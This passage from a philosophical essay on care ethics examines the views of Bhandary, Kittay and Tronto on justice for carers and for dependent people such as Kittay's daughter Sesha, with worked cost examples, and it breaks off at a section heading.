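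Edenberg supports the aim but points out that public education is coercive and that some parents will reject these lessons, for example because they believe, for religious or other reasons, that caring is naturally women's work. Liberals who follow Rawls's later work hold that the state must justify its policies to everyone with reasonable views. Bhandary justifies the lessons by the need to resist oppression. Edenberg thinks a broader justification is available but that Bhandary has not given it.

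In her reply, Bhandary declines to appeal to neutral values. She doesn't see why a theory of justice should make room for oppression, and she thinks it more respectful to state her own values openly. She also says that parents could withdraw their children from the lessons, as they can from some health classes in the United States. This makes the policy easier to accept but less effective, because the boys who missed the lessons would often be the ones whose families had taught them that caring is for girls.

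Engster objects to Bhandary's theory from the other side, arguing that its moral premises are too thin to support decent care for everyone, that the survival principle doesn't support some important kinds of care, and that Bhandary has little to offer except coercion if too few people choose to care.

Sesha's case supports the second point. An institution that fed her, kept her clean and left her in bed all day might satisfy the survival principle. Bhandary answers that a person with a severe disability legitimately needs more care than others do. But she also says that how much care people receive beyond survival will depend on their society, so Sesha would be much less assured of music and company than of meals.

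Bhandary in turn objects that theories like Engster's require that everyone have enough care, but don't track who goes short when there isn't enough, or who gives up their own needs to supply it. She cites research showing that doctors diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder less often in African American children than in white children, even though the African American children have more symptoms. A government that counted only diagnosed needs would think it was treating the two groups equally. Both critics are right, since Engster's standard gives a fuller account of how well a person should live, while Bhandary's map is better for finding out who bears the burden of providing care.

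On coercion, Bhandary accepts the conclusion that Engster finds troubling. If too few people volunteered even after boys had learned to care for others, she would conscript people into a national care corps and monitor its members' race and gender. She prefers this to relying on implicit pressures and social norms to supply carers. She argues that without clear guidelines for change, the old inequalities return, and that the people a society relies on for care are often people of colour.

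### Does the contract include Sesha?

Bhandary's principles depend on people knowing that they were once babies and will probably be old. But people also know that they will be capable adults for part of their lives, and Wolf argues that this gives them a reason to leave out anyone who won't be. He compares them to healthy people buying insurance, who want cover in case they become dependent but pay less if those who are already dependent are kept out. On this argument, they would exclude Sesha.

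Wolf considers three ways to deal with this. A theorist could deny that people like Sesha are subjects of justice, a position no one in this debate defends. Cynthia Stark's solution, which Bhandary adopts, is to leave such people out of the original position and bring them in later, when the parties draw up a constitution and set a social minimum. The difference principle would then cover only cooperating citizens, which answers the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that it could reduce everyone else to poverty to pay for medical procedures that barely keep a few people alive. Wolf replies that Stark's solution makes Sesha's claim to care much weaker than a claim of justice.

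His own solution is to have the people in the original position represent everyone, including lifelong dependents. He doesn't think the task impossible, since courts already appoint guardians to represent the interests of people who cannot speak for themselves. He isn't worried about Arrow's problem either, because people who might turn out to be taxpayers or carers would not agree to spend everything on the neediest.

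Bhandary thinks that Wolf has misunderstood the purpose of the original position. On her view, the people in it are a device for working out fair terms, and describing them as rational does not mean that only rational people have rights. She keeps them self-interested because carers suffer when others assume that they want to give, and because people who imagine themselves in someone else's place often get that person's needs wrong. She warns that if new technology one day lets people who cannot speak tell us what they value, their families should be ready for surprises. To show that Sesha has a claim, Bhandary uses what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and considered moral judgments until they fit together. One such judgment, for her, is that people with every kind of disability are full members of society, so principles that left them out would be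 wrong.

This gives the right result, but the result now comes from the judgment, when it was meant to come from the agreement. If the people in the original position voted to exclude Sesha, Bhandary would overrule them. Wolf's version seems simpler. People can remain self-interested, but they don't know whether they will be Sesha, one of her helpers or a stranger who pays taxes. Each then has a reason to protect all three, and the carers keep everything Bhandary wanted for them.

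Neither version settles who may decide for Sesha. Bhandary suggests that people in the original position would provide for her because they know they might have a relative like her. The Kantian philosopher Helga Varden objects that disabled people need laws about guardianship as well as resources, as does anyone too young or too ill to decide for themselves. Doctors, teachers and spouses also act for other people, as parents do. When Sesha's parents die, someone will need the authority to consent to an operation for her and to stop a care home from mistreating her. Varden looks to Kant for an account of such rights between individuals. Bhandary is willing to learn from Kantians, but prefers Rawls's self-interested model for judging how a society distributes care, and treats enforcement as a separate question. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap in what the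 theory can offer Sesha.

Kittay's critique defeats the kind of contract theory in which people owe justice only to those who can help or harm them. Rawls's theory can survive it, but only with amendments, and Kittay herself proposes some instead of rejecting the original position. Most of what she asks for carers follows once the people in the original position know that care is work and that they may have to do it. Sesha's place in the contract is a different problem, because no agreement can decide who is entitled to take part in it. Kittay says that Sesha counts because she is some mother's child, while Wolf says that Sesha counts because she has interests that someone can represent. On either view, a philosopher has to accept that Sesha counts before the contract can benefit her.

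## Kittay: the principle of doulia and support for carers

Kittay takes the doula's work as a model for what a society owes to everyone who cares for a dependent person. In some traditional cultures, other people do a new mother's housework and look after her for a few weeks, leaving her little to do except care for her baby. The doula is one of these helpers. Unlike a hired baby nurse, who often takes charge of the infant and displaces the mother, a doula looks after the mother so that the mother can look after the child.

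Kittay (1997), in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care*, calls the principle behind this practice doulia, from a Greek word for service. The Greek word also meant slavery, which fits poorly with a principle against exploiting carers. Kittay bases a principle of justice on the doula, whereas Engster later used the doula as an image for the state.

### Nested dependencies

Kittay was writing about welfare after the US Congress abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children in 1996. The programme had guaranteed poor families with children a basic income for sixty years. Women made up ninety percent of the adults on it, and its opponents complained that these women had become dependent on the state. Kittay answers that they depended on the state because their children depended on them. She calls an infant's dependency "inevitable" and the mother's "derivative", because caring for the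 infant leaves her little time to earn a living.

Whoever supports the mother needs support too. A husband who earns the family's money depends on his employer, and the employer depends on customers, interest rates and foreign competitors. Kittay calls these links "nested dependencies" and uses the term to answer politicians who think that a family with a working husband is self-sufficient. She adds that many jobs pay too little for such a family to live on, and cites 1994 figures in which nine percent of married couples were poor.

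The arrangement can be unfair to the wife even when her husband earns plenty. Since she has given up earning, she would suffer more than he would if the marriage ended, and she also has to think about what would happen to the children. Kittay borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people who live together both cooperate and compete, and that whoever would lose more from a separation has less bargaining power. She thinks carers would be in this weaker position to some degree even if men did as much of the caring as women.

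### Who repays whom

According to the principle of doulia, everyone has needed care to survive and thrive, so everyone should help create conditions in which others, including carers, can get the care they need. Kittay wants dependents to have good care, carers to be free from exploitation, and the relationship between them to last.

On this view, a dependent person's claim on a carer gives the carer a claim on others. A baby has a claim on his mother because he cannot feed himself. Feeding him takes time she would have spent earning her own living, so she has a claim on the people around her. If they cannot or will not help, she has a claim on the wider society.

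Doulia differs from exchange between equals, such as buying bread from a baker, in which each party gives something to the other. A baby fed by its mother cannot compensate her, so someone else has to. People reciprocate the care they received as children by caring for someone else, or by contributing to the cost when others do. Kittay compares this with Rawls's account of saving, in which each generation leaves something for the next and gets nothing back from it.

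The comparison also helps Kittay with a practical problem. If the state pays a woman to look after her own father, it may claim the right to supervise her, as any employer would. Kittay has reason to worry about this, because the American reformers who won pensions for mothers early in the twentieth century also inspected the mothers' housekeeping, monitored their sex lives and tried to make immigrant families give up their own ways of feeding and raising children. The reformers cared about the child and treated the mother as a means of reaching the child.

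Kittay replies that the right to complain about bad work belongs to the person the work was meant to benefit. In the baker's shop, that person is also the one who pays. When a daughter cares for her old father, the right to demand good care is his, whoever pays her. The state should make sure that she is paid and that she does not abuse or neglect him, but paying her gives it no further right to run their lives.

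This is a good argument against inspecting a carer's kitchen. It is less convincing as an argument against checking how public money is used, because taxpayers who fund an old man's care have an interest in knowing that he receives that care.

Doulia also faces a problem of justification. Like Engster's principle, it bases what people owe on the care they have received, and a selfish person can accept that they received care but deny that they owe anything for it. Kittay also argues that caring is a contribution to society. Employers need workers whom somebody has brought up, so they benefit from unpaid work and should help to pay for it. This gives most mothers a strong claim, but it gives a weaker one to someone who looks after a profoundly disabled adult, since that work will never supply employers with workers. Kittay insists that care for children and for old, ill and disabled people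 all counts equally as a contribution. This is true only if meeting a person's needs is itself a contribution, even when no one else benefits.

### Care as a primary good and a third principle

In *Love's Labor*, Kittay tries to give need this standing by revising Rawls's theory. She adds care to his list of primary goods. This good includes both the assurance people want that someone will look after them if they cannot look after themselves, and the ability to look after others without sacrificing too much of their own lives. She argues that it arises from a moral power to care, as Rawls's goods serve the powers he ascribes to citizens.

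With care on the list of primary goods, a theorist can count what a mother loses when she spends her evenings looking after an adult daughter. But listing a good doesn't guarantee anyone a particular amount of it. If the difference principle allowed trade-offs among the goods, a society might offer the mother a little more income instead of help.

Kittay therefore suggests adding a third principle of justice to Rawls's two. Reynolds (2016), in *Infinite Responsibility in the Bedpan*, quotes it as the primary principle of care ethics. Under this principle, people should receive care according to their need and give care according to their capacity, and social institutions should provide carers with resources and opportunities. The first two parts echo Karl Marx's slogan about abilities and needs, and the third is doulia. Kittay seems to have been tentative about the proposal, since its heading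 in Routledge's contents list for the book's second edition is "A Third Principle of Justice?"

The principle fills a gap that doulia alone would leave. Kittay's daughter Sesha has a claim to care because she needs it, whether or not she or her carers contribute anything to the economy. The principle also helps the daughter who nurses her father while her brothers do nothing. Her brothers have some capacity for care, so they violate the principle even if the state pays her well.

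However, asking people to give care according to their capacity could perpetuate inequality. A woman who spent her childhood helping with younger siblings will probably be better at caring than a brother who never had to. If capacity means the ability people have now, she should do more of the caring because she did more of it as a child. Kittay can avoid this result only if capacity includes what people could learn, so her theory needs her proposal to educate boys and men for caring work.

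Anyone who adds a principle to Rawls's two must decide where it ranks. If it comes last, a government could satisfy the others first and leave Sesha with whatever remained. If it comes before the basic liberties, the government could force people with a talent for nursing to become nurses. Kittay's criticism of Rawls for leaving Sesha until later counts against ranking the principle last, and her emphasis on carers' freedom counts against ranking it above the basic liberties.

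Kittay's later work moves further from Rawls. In 2015 she contributed an essay to a volume that Engster edited with Maurice Hamington. Its title, listed in *Research & Publications* on her website, describes justice as "fair terms of social life" for people who are inevitably dependent and inextricably interdependent. Rawls had looked for fair terms of cooperation. Sesha does not cooperate in his sense, but she has a social life with her parents, her helpers and the people who play music to her, so a theory that starts from social life includes her. But Rawls's idea of cooperation also implied that everyone who can contribute must do so. A theory of social life has to establish this duty separately, which the third principle would do.

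In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay explains what these terms would mean for disabled people. Laws against discrimination and guarantees of equal opportunity help those who can take up the opportunities, but they will not make Sesha self-supporting. She needs things that other people provide, such as attendants, equipment, suitable housing and transport, and Kittay thinks disabled people are entitled to them. Kittay also holds that the person must be able to use what others offer, so a van that cannot take someone's wheelchair does not count as care for that person.

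### Testing the Family and Medical Leave Act

In *Taking Dependency Seriously* (1995), Kittay tested the Family and Medical Leave Act against these ideas. The Act, which Congress passed in 1993, gave American workers up to twelve weeks of leave a year to look after a new baby or a seriously ill child, spouse or parent, or to recover from a serious illness of their own. Workers could return to their jobs afterwards, but the leave was unpaid, and private employers with fewer than fifty workers did not have to offer it.

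By the standard of doulia, the Act was a small step. It recognised that workers have people to care for and protected carers from losing their jobs, but it left the cost with the carer, which doulia is meant to prevent. The exemption for small employers also makes little sense on Kittay's view, because a baby's needs do not depend on how many workers his mother's employer has. Nor can a principle based on need limit help to a few kinds of relative. Kittay's 1997 paper mentions a gay man caring for a partner with AIDS. The Act, as passed in 1993, gave him no leave to do so.

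In 2012 the Supreme Court weakened the Act, as Barzilay (2013) points out in *Back to the Future*. It ruled in *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* that state employees could not sue their state for damages if it refused them leave for their own illness. This matters to carers too, because they sometimes fall ill themselves. Some states have gone further than Congress in supporting carers. California was the first to adopt paid family leave, in 2002.

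Kittay proposes a universal payment for caring, modelled on unemployment insurance. A mother could keep the money as pay for looking after her child or spend it on daycare, and a son could keep it for nursing his father or hire someone else to do so. Kittay names no sum, but says it must be enough for the carer to support herself and the dependent person. She also wants carers to have health insurance, housing, holidays, retraining when the caring ends, and a say in deciding what they need.

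Suppose a couple have a baby, and the wife earns $35,000 a year and the husband $50,000. If she takes twelve weeks of unpaid leave, the family loses about $8,100 in income. If he takes it, they lose about $11,500. After the leave ends, they have no further help.

Suppose the government pays for caring at $20 an hour for a forty-hour week, or $41,600 a year. Either parent could live on this while staying at home. But if one daycare worker on the same wage looks after four babies, each baby's share of her pay is only $10,400, before rent and other costs. The couple could put the baby in daycare, keep both salaries and still have much of the payment left over. If the government reduced the payment to the price of daycare, a single mother who wanted to stay at home could not live on it. Kittay's requirement that the payment support the carer rules out the lower figure, so the scheme must either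 be expensive or treat parents who go out to work differently.

The cost is much greater for someone like Sesha. If she needs someone with her for all 8,760 hours of the year, paying $20 an hour would cost about $175,000. Paying for only forty hours a week would leave her mother to do the other 128 unpaid. Kittay could reply that people already provide this care, mostly without pay. That is a good reason to share the burden more widely, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on one person when others are also waiting for support.

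Kittay prefers universal payments to programmes for the poor alone because the latter stigmatise the people who use them and are easy to cut. Critics say that universal programmes give most to people who need them least. She answers with the example of ramps and lowered kerbs, which cities built for disabled people but which help many others without becoming less useful to those who need them most. The comparison is imperfect because an extra person can use a ramp at almost no cost, whereas each extra payment costs as much as the last.

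### Would the payments keep women at home?

The Canadian philosopher Naïma Hamrouni (2015) thinks Kittay's policies would unintentionally strengthen the inequality they are supposed to remedy. In *La dépendance, les services publics, le care et le discours familialiste*, she grants that Kittay offers one of the best arguments for including disabled people and their carers in the social contract. She also accepts that Kittay would pay men and women alike and that Kittay wants them to share the work more fairly.

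The couple in the example show how this could happen. If they want a parent at home and the payment is $41,600, the family gains $6,600 if the wife leaves her job and loses $8,400 if the husband leaves his. She stays at home because employers pay women less, without anyone ordering her to, and after several years away from work she will earn less still. Hamrouni compares this to the bars of a cage, an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, in which each bar looks too slight to hold anyone but together they keep women in.

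Hamrouni also doubts that money makes up for isolation. Someone who divides her days between home and hospital has little chance to take part in politics or see friends, even if she has a salary. Hamrouni says Kittay's theory is mainly about who has the money, although justice between men and women also requires equal leisure, respect and influence over public institutions.

Hamrouni also objects that Kittay idealises the family. Kittay has said that family relationships are often the last protection very vulnerable people have against an uncaring society. Hamrouni replies that families also neglect and abuse old people and disabled girls. She points out that governments have used a similar picture, of cold institutions and loving homes, to justify closing public services and sending the work back to women. She prefers good public care that is small in scale and attentive to each person.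 For any care that families do provide, she mentions proposals that would require fathers to take leave or make the length of a mother's leave depend on the father's.

The objection is fair against the cash payment but not against everything Kittay proposes. Parents may spend the money on daycare, and in the example they would be richer if they did. Kittay also objects to some women going out to work by exploiting others, so she insists that paid carers should earn good wages. Whether the payment keeps women at home will therefore depend on whether there is daycare that parents trust. Kittay's proposal would be stronger if it guaranteed such care directly, since parents can't spend the payment on daycare where there are no places.

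### A politics of care

Another criticism is that Kittay does not explain how carers could win this support. The philosopher Rhiannon Lindgren argues in *Devising Opposition in Feminist Philosophies of Care* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that care ethicists treat care as an undervalued good and pay too little attention to who profits from it. She says societies have often justified domination as care for people who cannot care for themselves. She objects especially to Kittay's "transparent self", the carer who looks through her own needs to see another's, because women, and women of colour in particular, have had to learn this habit. Lindgren wants room for refusing to care, and suggests childcare collectives and union campaigns as forms of opposition.

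Kittay is aware of some of this. In 1997 she wrote that white women benefit from the caring work of women of colour, and wealthy women from that of poorer women. She returned to the subject in *The Moral Harm of the Global Heart Transplant* (2014), which concerns women who migrate to do care work. Their countries come to rely on the money they send home and are left with a "care deficit". She mentions a teacher from the Philippines who left five children behind to look after someone else's child. Engster's standard would allow this arrangement if everyone involved had adequate care. Doulia gives grounds for a further complaint, that the employer gets care for one child by disrupting the teacher's relationship with her own five.

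Kittay also has at least a strategy, which is to use universal benefits to give middle-class women a reason to defend the same programme as poor women. But it relies on voters and the state, and she has since become less confident about the state. In Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, a podcast interview, she says she used to think of the state as the "ultimate form of doulia", and now doubts whether this is wise, given how power works. She has become interested in communities where disabled people care for one another, partly because many people of colour have good reason to distrust officials. She admits that such communities often need a non-disabled helper. They would also find it hard to raise $175,000 a year for one member, so they probably could not replace public money.

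### Must the recipient complete the care?

Some disabled people distrust care because they have experienced paternalism, in which carers override people for their own good. Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement in the United States, defined independence as making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. Kittay respects this view but thinks it leaves out people like Sesha, who cannot make many decisions, and reduces the helper to an instrument of someone else's will. She wants relationships that avoid both paternalism and this treatment of helpers.

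Kittay's solution in *Learning from My Daughter* (2019) is that the recipient has to complete the care. She told Potma, in an interview in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care* (2016), that what a carer does becomes care only when the other person takes it up as care. Parents often believe their children will thank them later for what they do. If the children never do, Kittay says, "maybe what you did wasn't care."

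Kittay gives an example of how this changes what carers do. Sesha's helper Peggy was trying to get her to do exercises that a therapist had prescribed, but Sesha took no notice. Peggy eventually followed Sesha's gaze and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. Peggy had to learn to start from what Sesha was paying attention to.

Bennett (2023) explains in *Degrees of Care* that Kittay supports the idea by treating "care" as an achievement word, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A doctor may treat a patient without success but cannot cure him without success. In the same way, Kittay says, someone who waters a plant with what turns out to be vinegar has tried to care for it and failed.

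Bennett objects that this makes all care good care, although ordinary carers do better on some days than on others. A doctor can also cure an unconscious patient of pneumonia without the patient knowing. Kittay allows for such patients by saying that their bodies can take up care even if their minds cannot, but then completion means two different things, uptake by the mind and uptake by the body. The plant and the unconscious patient show that care should do some good, but not that the recipient has to endorse it.

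If care is good only when the person receiving it endorses it, then good care is by definition not paternalistic. Engster argues that this does not protect people in practice. Someone who has lived for years in a bad nursing home, for example, may be grateful for very little and so endorse poor care. Kittay could answer that endorsement isn't enough by itself, since she also requires care to help people flourish. Parents who expect their child to thank them later are a harder case for her, because they can only predict that the thanks will come, and most paternalists would predict the same.

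Engster's objective standard handles some cases better. If Sesha's muscles will waste without the exercises, Peggy has a reason to continue them even if Sesha never endorses them. But the standard does not require Peggy to look for the leaf. For that, Engster has to add attentiveness and responsiveness, which Kittay has always asked for. It seems best to treat the recipient's response as strong evidence about whether care is good, and to let other evidence outweigh it when the harm is serious.

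Under doulia, the right to demand good care belongs to Sesha, who can exercise it only through smiles, glances and resistance. The carer she is responding to is usually the one who interprets these signs. Kittay limits the state's role to preventing abuse and neglect, so a helper who was kind and reliable but always misread Sesha would break no rule that an official could enforce. Sesha would need another person who knew her well and was free to disagree with the helper.

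## Tronto: deciding democratically who must care

Kittay's principle of doulia calls for supporting people who are already caring for someone. Joan Tronto asks how they came to do it. Usually nobody openly decided. For example, one daughter may provide the care because she lives nearest or earns least, and everyone else has a reason to be busy. Tronto thinks a democracy should make these decisions in public and give everyone affected a voice.

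### The definition and its phases

Tronto starts from the broad definition of caring that she and Berenice Fisher published in 1990, which covers everything people do to maintain their world and live in it "as well as possible". In an excerpt from *Moral Boundaries* (1993), republished as *Defining Care*, Tronto (2008) explains that people can care for a piano or a river as well as a child, and that care need not be between just two people. She cites a survey of 186 non-industrial societies in which only five left children in the sole charge of their mothers. She excludes activities whose purpose is not to keep the world going, such as playing, creating a work of art and marketing a new product.

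Fisher and Tronto divided caring into four phases, and Tronto later matched each with a moral quality. In 2013 she added a fifth. The first four are easiest to follow in one of her own examples, the people who brought meals to AIDS patients:

1. *Caring about* means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. Somebody realises that people weakened by AIDS may be unable to shop or cook.
2. *Caring for*, which Tronto first called "taking care of", means accepting responsibility for meeting the need. An agency raises money, finds a supply of food and organises volunteers.
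3. *Care-giving* is the work itself, which takes competence. A volunteer arrives with a hot meal that the patient can eat.
4. *Care-receiving* is the response to the care, and noticing it takes responsiveness. A patient with limited mobility may want to feed himself, although the volunteer could do it faster and has other people to visit.
5. *Caring with* means that people's needs, and the ways of meeting them, fit a democracy's commitments to justice, equality and freedom for all. Its qualities include trust, respect and solidarity.

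The phases help show where care goes wrong, because different people often carry them out. A nurse may notice something that the doctor misses, but the doctor decides on the treatment. Officials may set the budget for a service they have never seen. Tronto also uses the phases to explain why giving money is not care-giving. A cheque helps someone take responsibility for a need, but somebody still has to shop, cook and wash up.

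Tronto thinks that people acquire these qualities through practice. In the interview *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), she recalls stopping to pay for petrol with her mother, a nurse. Her mother saw from a bruise that another customer was an abused woman. Tronto had not noticed the bruise, but says she now notices such things.

The phrase "caring with" came from a feminist reading group that discussed Tronto's manuscript in 2012 and told her she needed to show what was political about her idea. The first four phases could describe good nursing under any government. In the interview, she explains the fifth, caring with, using the example of a car breaking down on a motorway. One driver who stops to help has done something kind, but in a good society people help so regularly that everyone expects it, and this changes what each act of help means. In *Democratic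 Caring and Global Responsibilities for Care*, Tronto (2013) says that trust grows as people learn they can rely on others, and solidarity grows when they see that they are better off caring together than alone.

The fifth phase also adds a standard that the definition lacks. In the first chapter of *Caring Democracy*, available in Spanish as *Redefiniendo la democracia como resolución de conflictos sobre responsabilidades de cuidado* (Tronto 2023), Tronto recalls the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that the British justified colonial rule in India as care that would civilise and improve the people they governed. A feudal lord could likewise think that good care keeps serfs in their place. So Tronto holds that care can guide action only within a political theory, and hers is democratic. She treats justice as one of the commitments that a democracy already has, whereas Engster largely derives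 justice from care and Held weaves the two together.

### Responsibilities before goods

*Caring Democracy* (Tronto 2013) makes one question central to citizenship: "how should we best allocate care responsibilities in society?" Tronto thinks that politics should first settle who is responsible for caring, and that everyone should be as able as possible to take part in that decision. Most theories of justice start instead with who should have which goods. Rawls's theory distributes primary goods, for example, and Engster wants everyone to have enough care.

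One reason for this order is that someone has to turn goods into care. Suppose a government gives a frail man $300 a week. It has decided what he gets, but not who will cook for him or come when he falls at night. If no one decides that, whoever did the work before will probably keep doing it. In the 2024 interview, Tronto similarly complains that social democracies deliver services without thinking enough about the relations between those who give and receive care.

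Tronto also gives a reason based on equality. She argues that citizens are equal because all of them receive care, whereas most democratic theories start from independent adults. Needs differ between people and from day to day, but everyone has them. If citizens were equal only as independent adults, anyone who needed a lot of help, or spent all day giving it, would look like a lesser citizen. Democracies kept servants and women from voting partly because they were not considered independent.

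Tronto's criticism of Deliberation Day shows how easily theorists overlook this work. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that the government should pay everyone to spend a day each year debating politics with their neighbours. Tronto asks who would watch the children, make lunch and collect the rubbish. The people doing these jobs would miss the debate, even though it is meant to be open to everyone.

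The order can't be strict, however. Tronto herself says that good care takes materials, time and skill, so a town that made someone responsible for an old man without giving her any of these would have settled very little. Tronto's point is best read as being about which question to ask first, since people can work out what carers need once they know who will provide the care.

### The passes

Tronto says that some people have to take up their caring responsibilities while others get "passes" that excuse them. People get a pass when they are believed to be doing something more important. She names five passes in *Caring Democracy*.

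The protection pass goes to people who guard others, such as soldiers and police officers, and traditionally to men in general as defenders of their families. Their work may be dangerous and necessary, but the pass lets them count it as their whole contribution and leave the washing and nursing to others. Nobody has to explain why a woman who lifts patients all day should then do the housework, while a man who guards a building all day should not.

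The production pass excuses people from caring because they are busy at work. In *Who Cares?*, Tronto compares it with the old practice of letting drafted men send substitutes. She objects that it marks caring as an inferior duty. The pass also treats working hours as fixed, so caring has to fit around a sixty-hour job as though nobody had chosen those hours. Tronto's alternative is for everyone to work less or spend some time each day caring.

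Tronto saw early on that this pass could go to a different group. In the 1980s she told her students about a "feminist nightmare", in which women would enter the best-paid professions and leave care work to people of a lower class or another race. She thinks this has in some ways happened.

People who use the pass for taking care of their own really are caring, which makes the excuse harder to criticise. Parents who pay for tutoring and move to a district with better schools are doing their best for their children. But they also affect what is left for other people's children, and they have decided alone where "their own" ends. In the 2024 interview, Tronto says we need not be disturbed that people care most for those closest to them, but only if they are willing to support everybody else in doing the same.

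The holder of a bootstrap pass appeals to personal responsibility, saying that he managed through hard work and other people can too. Tronto thinks personal responsibility is good, but objects to treating it as the only kind that counts. She compares a student who lives on campus with one who commutes from home and helps to support a family. The first may look more responsible to a professor, but a child or an old relative who relies on the second would disagree. The bootstrap pass hides the decision to judge both students as if they had started from the same place.

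Finally, the charity pass excuses people who give. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, in an endorsement of *Caring Democracy*, describes people with this pass as helping only the few they choose. A donor to a children's hospital may do much good, but the donor alone decides which needs matter and when to stop giving, and patients with a less appealing illness have no say.

*Who Cares?* adds the excuse of being bad at caring. Tronto answers that women and servants seem naturally good at it because others have expected them to do it, and that people who are bad at it can improve with practice. On this view, a brother who never learned to nurse his father cannot use that as a reason to leave the nursing to his sister.

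### Privileged irresponsibility

Tronto calls the advantage that these passes give "privileged irresponsibility". She introduced the term in 1993, and the phases of care explain how it works. Nobody can take responsibility for a need without noticing it, and privileged people can avoid noticing. Tronto imagines an employer who says, "I pay my maid the going rate". Even if that is true, the maid may be unable to keep her own household on the money, and may have to scramble to find someone to mind her children while she minds her employer's. The employer has broken no agreement and feels no ill will, but the maid's problem never comes up.

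This account differs from an ordinary complaint about selfishness because an unfair arrangement can last for generations without anyone deliberately refusing to help. It also gives the daughter who nurses her father a more exact complaint against her brothers, one of whom has a demanding job and the other small children. Either excuse might be a good one, but the brothers have assumed so without having to put their reasons to her.

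Critics of privilege can be unfair too, if they treat every exemption from care as a trick. Some people are too ill, too poor or too busy with other necessary work to do more. Tronto needs a way to tell these cases from the rest, and she looks for it in fair discussion rather than in a rule written in advance.

### What a just allocation needs

In *Against Good Caring?*, Tronto (2014) pictures this discussion as a game in which everyone sits at one table and shares out responsibilities. She takes the idea from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who thinks of morality as something people work out together. Tronto wants an ethics that puts people and responsibilities "in the right places with respect to each other". People can spoil the game by excluding those to whom they want to give the hardest jobs, or by claiming more important duties to exempt themselves.

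To prevent exclusion, both the people who give care and those who receive it have to take part in decisions about care. Tronto includes paid workers from abroad. Rich countries often let them in, officially or not, to look after citizens, but keep them out of these decisions. In 2005 she proposed that anyone in a caring relation with a citizen should become a citizen. By 2024 she had extended the idea to the worker's family abroad, and proposed that the employer also become a citizen of the worker's country. She calls this "one of my ideas that nobody likes very much". Few states would adopt it, but a country can give such workers a say without making their whole families citizens.

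Tronto does not want everyone to do the same amount of caring. In *The Political Dimension of Care*, an interview with Casalini and Re, she says that people's needs and abilities differ, so imposing one responsibility on everybody would be unjust. In a passage of *Caring Democracy* that they ask her about, she writes that citizens should share "the duty to reflect upon the nature of care responsibilities". Some people may therefore be excused from some caring, but they have to give their reasons to those who will do the work in their place, and those people can reject those reasons.

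No allocation is final either, because meeting one need usually reveals another, and people who can give a lot of care at forty may need it at eighty. Tronto says that citizens will have to adjust their responsibilities constantly, and she doubts that a centrally controlled economy could do this flexibly enough. In *Care*, Tronto (2013) also warns that care may become parochial, reaching only people nearby, or paternalistic, following the carers' views over those of the people they look after. A regular review could check for both. In the 2024 interview, she suggests that governments ask how each policy change will affect care, which would prompt a review whenever, say, a city closed a bus route.

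### A town decides who looks after its old people

Suppose a town has 12,000 adults, of whom 400 are frail old people who each need fifteen hours of help a week, or 6,000 hours in all. Three hundred relatives, mostly wives and daughters, provide 4,200 of these hours, an average of fourteen each. Paid aides provide another 1,200. Nobody provides the remaining 600, so some old people stay in bed all afternoon with no one to help them up.

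Tronto would have the council begin with the 6,000 hours, whereas a council that began with goods would ask how to divide its budget for old people and might send each of them a cheque. On Tronto's approach, the relatives would need to be at the meeting, so someone else would have to sit with their parents that evening. The aides should be there too, although many of them live in a cheaper town and cannot vote in this one. Some of the old people could speak for themselves. Others would need people who knew them well to speak for them, preferably not only the relative who wanted a rest from caring.

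People would then have to defend their exemptions. A police officer on night shifts might persuade the others that she already does her part. The owner of a local firm might say his staff cannot leave before six, and an employee whose mother needs supper at five might point out that he sets the hours. A man who gives generously to the hospice might learn that it takes only the dying, and that most of the 400 will live for years.

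Someone proposes that every adult do an equal share of the care, which sounds fair and would take each of them only half an hour a week. But an old woman who needed fifteen hours would then have thirty different helpers a week, some of them strangers who had never bathed anyone. So the meeting decides to pay aides for 2,400 more hours a week. The aides cover the 600 missing hours and take over 1,800 from the relatives, whose average falls from fourteen hours to eight. At $20 an hour, the extra hours cost $48,000 a week, or about $208 a year for each adult in the town. The firm's owner agrees to let workers with frail parents leave at four.

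Six months later the town reviews the arrangement and hears about problems that the budget would not have shown. The old people report being put to bed at half past six because the aides' shift ends at seven. The aides say they would work later if the town paid for a taxi home, since the last bus goes at a quarter past seven.

A good official might have arrived at much the same plan without a meeting, and more cheaply. But the meeting lets relatives and aides object before the plan takes effect, and it makes the police officer's exemption something the town has granted and can withdraw. It also brings in information that officials often lack. However, meetings take time, and carers have the least of it. A well-off resident can still pay $208 and never help anyone out of bed, which comes close to hiring a substitute for the army. Tronto's theory does not forbid this, but the resident would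 have to defend it in front of the aides.

### Does the definition cover everything?

Critics often say that Fisher and Tronto's definition of care is too broad. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) grants that "almost everything we do touches upon care". She replies that the definition applies only at the most general level, and that people can use narrower ones for particular purposes. One caring practice can also be part of another. Cleaning hospital sheets is part of running a ward, which is part of helping patients recover.

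Tronto also argues that narrow definitions leave out work that matters politically. If care must be face to face, a hospital's laundry workers and cleaners are not carers. In the United States, such jobs have often gone to people regarded as inferior because of their race, class or gender. Anyone who studies only nurses and mothers will get a misleading picture of who does care work. This is a good reply, and it gives Tronto an advantage over Engster, whose definition covers only direct help to individuals.

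Tronto has, however, widened her definition of care. In 1993 she excluded production and most kinds of protection. She excluded protection because it starts from an enemy's bad intentions rather than another person's needs. She later counted both as forms of care. In the 2024 interview she says that everybody cares, though some care for the wrong things, such as money or their own ego. She now describes "wealth care" and "protective care" as kinds of bad care.

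If guarding people is a form of care, the police officer has no pass that excuses her from caring. She is instead claiming that her kind of care should count in place of other kinds. Tronto's complaint can still apply, because someone has to decide how much a night on patrol is worth compared with a night at a bedside. But the definition no longer helps with that decision, because almost all of the town's useful work now counts as care and people still have to judge which work matters most.

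Tronto accepts this and says citizens need to get better at making judgments. She does not give them much to judge by, since what living "as well as possible" means depends partly on a society's values. She points out that people now call some things child abuse that they called corporal punishment a generation ago. This makes the standard flexible, but a society with worse values would apply it just as confidently.

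### What if the majority chooses badly?

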